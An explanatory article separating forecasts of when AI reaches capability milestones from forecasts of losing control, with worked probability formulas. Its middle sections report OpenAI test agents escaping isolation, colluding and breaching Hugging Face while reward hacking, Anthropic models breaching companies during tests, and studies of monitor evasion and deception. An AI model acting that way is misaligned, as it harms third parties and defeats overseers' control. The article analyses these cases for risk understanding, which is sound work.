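# AI Capability Timelines and Forecasts of Losing Control

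## What the two forecasts are

A capability timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will first reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do all the work of a human AI researcher. A control-failure forecast is an estimate of how likely it is that an AI system will act outside the limits people have set for it and that nobody will stop it in time. Newspapers often treat the two as one, and forecasters sometimes do too. They are easy to confuse because most of the systems people fear losing control of would be much more capable than today's, so a forecast of when AI will reach that level can be mistaken for a forecast of when people will lose control of it.

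The difference became pressing in November 2026, when several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within a couple of weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described a similar shift in the warnings. People who had once placed the worst outcomes perhaps a decade away now spoke of the next few years. Those outcomes include an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people decide what happens in the world.

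### Capability timelines

A timeline forecasts when AI will reach a capability milestone, which is a particular level of ability. Nobody knows the date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and then summarizes the forecast with the median, the date by which she thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. The milestone they forecast was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical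 tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is demanding, since a system that could replace every programmer but was a mediocre tax lawyer would not meet it.

The institute first asked how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range predictions) both answered 80%. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

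The words "supposing that this does happen" make the second answer a conditional probability, the chance of one thing assuming that another occurs. For example, there might be an 80% chance of rain this week and a 50% chance that a weak roof leaks if it rains. The 50% is conditional on rain. The overall chance that rain leaks through the roof this week is 80% of 50%, or 40%. In symbols, P(leak | rain) = P(leak and rain) / P(rain) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

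The panel's figures combine in the same way. The panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%. The overall chance of AGI is then roughly 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% later than 2050, the date headlines quote. This calculation is rough because each number is a median over many people, and no single panelist necessarily holds all of these views.

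The same survey shows how much the choice of milestone matters. The institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster's date was 2028, and the median member of the public's was 2037. The same experts, surveyed in the same weeks, put this milestone twenty years earlier than the other one.

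Some evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts are too late. Its median expert expected the longest such task at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But this estimate is based on software tasks with clear success criteria, so it is only weak evidence of when an AI will outdo professionals in every office job.

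### The spread of dates in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems speed up their own development and, in one ending, wipe out humanity. The project's milestones are more closely tied to AI companies than the panel's milestone is. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

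Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained how the group forecasts a date from present data. It used to rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. But nobody could say what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. The group now prefers to start from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It subtracts one from that speed-up, estimates how quickly the result doubles, and extends the trend to the level an Automated Coder would provide. For example, going from 1.5 times normal speed to 2 times is one doubling, and going from 2 times to 3 times is another.

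The group's dates have moved both ways within a year. At the end of 2025, a revised model moved the forecast for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in all areas, later, to 2034. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the timelines slightly.

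The large change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

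A METR report of 5 November on the pace of work inside Anthropic changed their minds. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. That range is too wide to be a firm basis for a forecast. As Mother Jones pointed out, Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, so almost nobody outside the company can check it. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published hastily and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

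Others who looked at the same evidence changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (18 November), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

Naam reached the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 22 November. He used data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI in their own daily work. From June to October, the length of task that AI handles inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would have predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released the same detail. METR's estimate and Naam's finding therefore concern different companies and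 different measures, so both could be correct.

Forecasts for what people loosely call human-level AI run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Some of this spread is real disagreement about the pace of progress, but a good part probably comes from differences in what was being forecast and when. Replacing the researchers at one AI company is a much narrower task than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job, and the panel answered half a year before METR's November report.

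### Forecasts of losing control

A control-failure forecast needs an event defined precisely enough that people could later agree whether it happened. It usually needs a deadline too. It may also include a condition, such as "if companies build superintelligence", in which case it gives a conditional risk, the probability of losing control if that condition is met.

The severe event in most of these forecasts is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition. Neither does a misbehaving program that an engineer shuts down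 an hour later, though that might be a brief, repairable control failure.

Loss of control has an active and a passive form. In the active form, which Bengio and colleagues concentrate on, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people gradually lose control by relying too much on AI for decisions and important social functions, without any system working against them. The passive form is hard to forecast by date because there may be no day on which anyone could say it had happened.

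Not everyone uses "loss of control" this way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition. They proposed three degrees: "deviation" for events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent and maximally severe events such as human extinction. They also quote a US Senate bill whose list of qualifying behaviour includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which, read literally, would cover very minor incidents.

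The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls somewhere between the other two. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), it describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it does not require the loss to be permanent. The same forecaster could consistently give a probability near 100% under the Senate wording and a small one under that of Bengio and colleagues, so anyone comparing two published percentages first has to check which definition each one uses.

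Loss of control is also distinct from several things that tend to travel with it:

- **Extinction** is one possible result of losing control, and a disputed one. Bengio and colleagues record that some experts find it plausible and others do not. People could lose control of AI systems for good and go on living.
- **Misuse** means that a person employs AI to do harm, say in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. The system does what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues file this under malicious use and put loss of control under malfunctions, though they allow that someone might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, which blurs the line.
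- **"AI catastrophe"** in general covers all of these and more. A person who puts it at 10% may be thinking mostly of engineered pandemics and hardly at all of runaway machines.

### Stating one without the other

The panel's AGI forecast is only a timeline. An expert who answers "2050" is predicting what an AI system will be able to do by then and what it will cost to run, not whether people will be able to stop it. In the survey, 57.5% of experts also expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, but someone can expect a good outcome on balance and still put the chance of losing control at 1%, or at 20%.

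Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave the opposite case in TIME on 3 October 2026. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This forecast is about extinction, which is narrower than loss of control, and it has no deadline. Irving wrote that what people do over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome, but he did not say that the deaths would happen in that period. He also disclaimed any precision, and the figure is meant to convey that several basic disputes about AI safety remain open.

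Irving gave his timeline separately. Reed (2026) interviewed him in June for *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. He thought then that superintelligence could come within two to three years, but readily allowed that it might take 10 to 20. Someone could accept those dates and reject the 50%, perhaps because they trust the companies' safety plans more. Another person could expect superintelligence in 2070 and think it will almost certainly kill everyone.

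Other risk forecasts specify different things. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. His figure has a deadline, so it depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive in a way that Irving's does not. One person could hold both views, so the figures don't show that Irving is five times as worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave a condition but no date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his warning, which begins "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

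Press coverage is less careful to separate the two forecasts. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* used the label "doom timeline" for the AI Futures Project's revised model. The model included dates for automated coding and superintelligence but, as the article itself noted, not for AI dominating humankind.

Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Separately, he called it unlikely but a realistic possibility that humanity loses control over the future that year. If his first estimate had been 20% or 70%, it is not obvious what the second should have been. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier by a year or more in a single post. A change like that raises the risk of losing control if safeguards would otherwise have been ready in time, but not if none were coming.

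## Why reaching a capability differs from losing control

Whether safeguards are ready in time depends on control adequacy, which is whether people can understand, limit, stop and correct an AI system well enough for the way it is actually used. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft letters, and a clerk reads each one before it goes out. The hospital then has the same model run its computer network overnight, with authority to change settings and nobody on duty. The model is no more capable than before, but it now does work that nobody checks, so control is no longer adequate.

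Whether an AI has reached a capability milestone depends only on the AI and, to some extent, what it costs to run. An AI that can do all of a human researcher's work can do it regardless of who supervises it. Whether people have adequate control over an AI also depends on the job they give it and their means of checking it. Control can therefore get worse even when no model improves, for instance if a company gives an old model passwords to more systems or stops reading its logs.

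Putting a person in the loop is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour may have the authority but not the time to assess each one, which makes her approval largely a formality.

### What has to come together

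Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems could take control away from people only if they have capabilities that could undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Capability timelines cover only the first of these conditions.

The relevant capabilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and setting up copies on new computers. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, what smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. So even a perfectly accurate capability timeline would not show when loss of control becomes possible, because nobody knows which milestone marks that point.

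Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because training had given it a different goal from the one they intended. A more capable agent with the same goal would still have gone to the old spot, only faster.

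The deployment environment covers how important the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. A model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed only two requirements: greater capabilities and their use to undermine control. Adding deployment matters for forecasting because people decide where to deploy a system, and competition may push them to grant more access than their safeguards justify. Stix and colleagues recommend acting on deployment now because they think capabilities and propensities are too poorly understood to act on.

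Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to turn a similar list into a measurement. They scored AI models on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), using 29 tasks, and multiplied the results:

Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Because the formula is a product, a score near zero on any one factor keeps the total near zero. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 has a total of 0.084. Raising its capability score from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the total to 0.108, while halving its evasion score instead would reduce it to 0.042.

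The researchers then put 13 models through 400 simulated situations. They counted a failure when a model completed a harmful objective without being caught by a second AI monitoring it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro was considerably more prone to failure than GPT-5.2 despite having similar capabilities.

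They also retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to counter its worst tendencies and told the monitor what to look for. The model's failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, while its average score on tests of general ability barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7.

The 0.84 correlation is less impressive than it looks. The researchers built each situation by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list that the score measures, so some correlation is to be expected. Across individual pairs of model and situation, the correlation was 0.57. All the situations were also simulated, and in several of the printed examples the instructions push the model toward the harmful goal.

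A bigger limitation for forecasting is that the score has no term for deployment. It includes monitoring evasion instead, which is mostly a trait of the model. A model would get the same overall score whether a company connected it to a power grid or to nothing, so forecasters can't use the score to measure whether controls are adequate.

### The capability–control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki compare capability and control in a formula:

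G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is the consequential capability of AI systems in a particular use at time t. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The difference, G(t), is the capability–control gap. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens (dG/dt > 0). A capability timeline is at most a forecast of C_AI(t).

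Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a widening gap does not necessarily mean people are losing control. Control depends on which side of a boundary the gap is on. Suppose safeguards are adequate as long as the gap is below 10. Control is then still adequate after the gap grows from 2 to 6, and still inadequate after it shrinks from 15 to 12. Nobody has established where the actual boundary lies.

Capability and control also have no common unit. One might measure capability in hours of human work that an AI can do unaided, and control in the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Putting both on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't help, because someone still has to decide how many points of capability one point of control offsets.

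Whether capability is outpacing control can depend on how much a point on each scale counts. Suppose capability rises from 40 to 60 and control rises from 50 to 60. If the points count equally, capability rises by 10 more than control. If a point of control counts double, the two rise equally, and if it counts triple, control rises by 10 more.

A single number can also hide the most important weakness. If a company greatly improved its monitoring of what an AI writes but left one route to the internet unguarded, its total for control would go up even though the system could still get out. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer a separate requirement for each way control could fail. They use G(t) only as shorthand, not as a probability of catastrophe.

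That caution is right, though it means the formula is not very useful. It also applies to the familiar claim that AI is outpacing people's ability to control it. Nobody can check that claim until someone says which capability, safeguards and use they mean.

### The same milestone with and without control

Suppose two companies each build an Automated Coder in the same week. One runs it in isolated workspaces, has people and separate programs check its changes, and can undo those changes. The other lets it administer the computers that train and monitor its successor, and nobody reads the logs. A forecaster who predicted that week would be right about both companies, but the second would be more likely to lose control of its system.

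The outcome depends on the system's tendencies and the company's care as well as the date. If the system tends to pursue goals that its developers did not intend, the careful company has a good chance of noticing and correcting this, but the careless one may not find out until it can no longer regain control. If the system has no such tendency, even the careless company may keep control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make the general point that alignment with the developers' aims is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, and people might still control an unaligned one with strong enough safeguards.

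AI models have passed one narrow programming milestone after another, and engineers still routinely stop, correct and replace them. Nobody has yet seen a company reach a general milestone and permanently lose control of the resulting system.

The distinction may matter less for superintelligence. If no safeguard could contain such a system, its propensities alone would determine whether humans lost control. Someone who also expects those propensities to be bad could reasonably forecast nearly the same date for superintelligence and loss of control. But that forecast requires two additional claims, one about safeguards and one about propensities, and each needs its own evidence.

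### The breaches of July 2026

Control can also fail well before AI reaches any general milestone. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was still about two years away. That July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions on a computer by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

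OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. The company had been measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated test environments. From 8 July some of them escaped and reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into some of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

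OpenAI gave outside researchers access to records of the agents' actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

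Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, the day after an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had largely died down without OpenAI stopping it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply from 12 July because many of the test runs had ended and the agents had not found what they were looking for. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Five days later it halted all training and use of the research model.

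People regained control, but doing so required a company-wide response and rebuilding a computer cluster. This was a control failure but not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before agents again reached the internet.

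So the monitoring partly worked, but the step from an alert to a decision failed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication with one another was. Better detection software might not have helped much, since people had already seen the evidence and misjudged it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reported that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three breaches happened during exercises in which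 the model had to find a piece of secret data on another machine.

Anthropic found these breaches afterward in its test records, published them, and announced changes. There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the runs were exercises in breaking into computers. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that a third company, Meta, disclosed a similar case in early August.

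### Ability, set-up and propensity

The OpenAI incident depended heavily on the models' capabilities. The agents found software flaws that the developers did not know about, worked for days and built on one another's results. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Much weaker models in the same environment would probably have got stuck.

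It also depended on mistakes and choices in the test. OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that surround them in ChatGPT. The company was testing its own models after an embarrassing incident, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion. But if it is even roughly right, models with the same underlying abilities were far less dangerous in one setting than in another.

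In Anthropic's case the set-up probably mattered more. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no access. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything, and they could have treated a real company's server as part of the exercise. Ability still played some part, since a model that was poor at hacking would have done little with the open connection.

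OpenAI's agents cheated when they could have given up, and neither their ability nor the set-up explains why. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well without doing the task as designed. It says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. They also report that the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical, but joined in anyway. This willingness to cheat is the propensity component. A better-designed test would not have removed it, and it could have shown up on another occasion.

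Wijk and colleagues are the best independent source on this, but they spent only six days in total at OpenAI and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

The Korea Times reported that some observers responded to the incidents by pointing out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. The same models may therefore not behave as badly in ordinary use. But this is little reassurance about control, because whether control is adequate depends on human choices like disabling guardrails.

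### What the research record covers

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require, because agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgement looks less secure after the July incident, in which a group of agents kept working for days. Individual agents came and went, but new ones could pick up what earlier ones had left on the message board. The incident still falls well short of the sustained evasion that Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

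In October, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 experimental studies covering eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. For each study, three members of the team independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible".

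Uuk and colleagues use this phrase to mean that evidence for the risk exists but has serious weaknesses. They give no probability, so the phrase does not mean "unlikely". The most common weakness was artificial test conditions. No study rated highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

The verdict rests on studies of systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't account for the July incidents. They would probably strengthen the evidence on reward hacking. The review found that nobody had confirmed that reward hacking emerges under natural conditions. In July it led to a real intrusion into another company, although under unusual test conditions.

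These findings add much less evidence about self-preservation. Wijk and colleagues saw agents gather information for the group by running experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Uuk and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI systems that resist correction and seek power for themselves. Agents that try to trick a scorer are at most a partial example of this.

The review also disagrees with Huang and colleagues about situational awareness, a model's ability to recognize its own circumstances, such as being under test. Huang and colleagues gave their models an average score of 0.71 out of 1 and called the ability well established. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", partly because existing tests can't separate self-knowledge from memorized text. Newer models explain some of the difference. But a forecaster who relies on a high score has to assume that the test measures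 awareness, which is still an open question.

### Control handed over gradually

Uuk and colleagues leave out the passive form of loss of control, often called gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a sequence in which people transfer authority over important decisions to AI systems, and their ability to steer those decisions then weakens. The loss becomes permanent when there is no longer a realistic way to restore that ability.

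A tax office might start using AI to draft its rulings while an officer still makes each decision. A few years later, every officer approves several hundred drafts a day. Then the office stops training people to decide cases by hand, and other agencies build their own systems around its output. All of this could happen without the software becoming more capable.

Delegation alone is not a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It is hard to know whether these options would work in practice. For example, a tax office may have a written manual procedure that nobody has used for ten years, and the office would have to try the procedure to find out whether it still works.

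Earlier capability could still bring an earlier handover, because better AI makes delegation more attractive and an organisation whose rivals delegate may feel that it has to follow. But limited systems can take over a great deal if enough institutions depend on them, and institutions can also be slow to adopt very capable ones. The date of a milestone is therefore only a loose guide to when this kind of loss of control would happen.

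### The point of no return

In an October 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters most is the point of no return, rather than the day an AI takes over. The point of no return is when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It might come years before classic milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI.

The point of no return is defined by loss of control, not by what any system can do. Suppose a company unknowingly trains an AI with harmful goals and puts it in charge of building its successors, and a takeover follows three years later. If nobody could have detected or reversed the problem after the first month, the point of no return came in that month, however weak the AI was then. AI can also reach a capability milestone without a point of no return, as long as people can still correct or shut down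 what they have built. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could still shut down its models.

The date of the point of no return is more useful than a capability milestone for deciding how long there is left to act, but it is much harder to forecast. People can test whether a system has a stated ability. To identify a point of no return, they would have to know what would have happened if someone had tried harder to prevent the outcome. The date also depends on who is acting, since a government that can close data centres may have months left after a small research group has lost all its influence. Better safeguards could delay the point of no return, or prevent it, without changing when systems reach any capability milestone.

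## How an arrival date enters a risk estimate

A forecaster can estimate the chance of losing control by combining a timeline for a capability milestone with a view of how dangerous the milestone would be. For each date when the milestone might arrive, she estimates how likely people are to lose control if it arrives then. She weights each estimate by the probability of that date and adds up the results. How much a change in the timeline affects the overall estimate depends on whether that estimate covers only losses of control by a certain date, and on whether she thinks the danger varies with when the milestone arrives.

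### The formula

Write D for the deadline and t for a possible year of arrival. The chance of losing control by the deadline is:

P(loss by D) = Σ P(arrival in t) × P(loss by D | arrival in t) + P(no arrival by D) × P(loss by D | no arrival by D)

Σ means adding up the product for every year t up to the deadline. P(arrival in t) comes from the timeline, and P(loss by D | arrival in t) is the conditional risk. The term after the plus sign is the chance that people lose control by the deadline without the milestone having arrived.

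Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in 2030, a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and a 20% chance of not arriving by 2050. A forecaster thinks the chance of losing control by 2050 is 20% if the milestone arrives in 2030, 10% if it arrives in 2040, and 1% if it hasn't arrived by 2050. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 12.2%.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so only its inputs can be disputed. People often forget the term after the plus sign, which is the largest for some events. An AGI timeline doesn't help forecast whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment, for example, because OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026 without being AGI. For a takeover by superintelligence, the same term is probably close to zero.

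### When moving the dates changes nothing

Suppose the conditional risk is the same number, c, for every arrival date, and the forecast has no deadline. Let A be the chance that the milestone ever arrives. Leaving aside loss of control without the milestone, the total is:

Σ P(arrival in t) × c = c × A

The total no longer depends on when the milestone arrives. If c is 10% and the milestone is certain to arrive eventually, the total is 10% whether it arrives in 2028 or 2080. Including loss of control without the milestone doesn't change this, because that part depends on A and not on the dates.

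Irving's 50% estimate has no deadline. If he thought the danger was the same whenever smarter-than-human AI arrived, learning that it would arrive in 2028 rather than 2032 would give him no reason to change his estimate.

Evidence that a milestone is close tends to make people surer that it will arrive at all. If the probability that it ever arrives (A) goes from 80% to 95%, and the probability of losing control if it does (c) stays at 10%, the total risk rises from 8% to 9.5%. This increase is justified because the evidence makes it less likely that AI never reaches the milestone. Someone who was already certain it would arrive eventually has no such reason to raise their estimate.

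### What a deadline does

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability, over time, of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. If that probability is calculated only up to a fixed date, an earlier arrival date for AI raises it even if AI is no more dangerous.

For example, suppose people have a 20% chance of eventually losing control after a milestone, and that if they do, it is equally likely to happen at any point in the following 20 years. The forecast asks about losing control by 2050:

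| Milestone arrives | Eventual risk | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 20% | 0% |
| 2045 | 20% | 5% |
| 2040 | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |

Moving the arrival from 2060 to 2045 puts some of the risk before the deadline, and moving it again to 2030 leaves more years before the deadline in which control could be lost. Let t be the arrival year, D the deadline, c the probability that control is eventually lost given arrival, and F(s) the share of those losses that happen within s years of arrival. The conditional risk by the deadline is then c × F(D − t). F can't fall as s grows, so an earlier arrival can't lower this risk as long as c is constant.

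The delay between the arrival of advanced AI and a disaster can matter a lot for risk estimates with near deadlines. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that in the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems become superintelligent in 2027 but kill almost everyone only in 2030. They wait until they are sure they can survive without people. That scenario would not count toward the probability of extinction by the end of 2029.

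Hubinger's extinction forecast covers only the next decade, so he could reasonably raise it if he came to expect advanced AI sooner, even if his opinion of the companies' safety work hadn't worsened. When a forecast like this rises, readers can't tell which of the two views changed unless the forecaster also gives a figure with no deadline or one conditional on advanced AI arriving.

A conditional risk that doesn't depend on the arrival date is also different from a constant yearly risk. Suppose people have a 1% chance of losing control every year after a milestone. The chance of losing it by 2100 is then about 50% if the milestone arrives in 2030 and 39% if it arrives in 2050. Over an unlimited period, both figures approach 100%. Anyone who thinks the total risk is well below 100% must expect the yearly risk to shrink eventually, presumably because people learn to control the systems.

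### Lifland's forecast of 2022

In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) asked other forum users how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. He knew of many surveys about timelines or risk, but none that asked how the risk varied with the timeline. He also gave his own answers, which he called exploratory, along with his rough chances of AGI arriving in each period.

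The last two columns below keep his conditional risks but replace his arrival chances with ones that put arrival much earlier. These new chances are illustrative and aren't anyone's forecast.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Lifland's weight | Contribution | Illustrative weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 60% | 36.00% |
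| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 25% | 13.75% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 10% | 5.00% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 5% | 2.25% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 57.00% |

Lifland's weights are clearly out of date. The first period has passed, and in 2022 he gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 37% chance before 2040. Less than three years later, he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, and he told AXRP that by then the whole team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year for AI to automate all human work. At one point in 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a site that collects predictions from the public, was November 2030.

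The illustrative weights raise the chance of AGI before 2030 from 9% to 60%, but they raise the total risk by less than seven percentage points. His conditional risks fall by only five points from one period to the next, so the total depends little on which period AGI arrives in.

The part of the total that comes from arrivals before 2040 changes far more, from about 21% to about 50%. Most of this is due to the dates alone. If the conditional risk had been 50% in every period, the total would have stayed at 50%, but the part from arrivals before 2040 would still have risen from 18.5% to 42.5%. Someone could therefore truthfully report that the risk from AI by around 2040 had more than doubled, even though the total risk from AI had barely changed.

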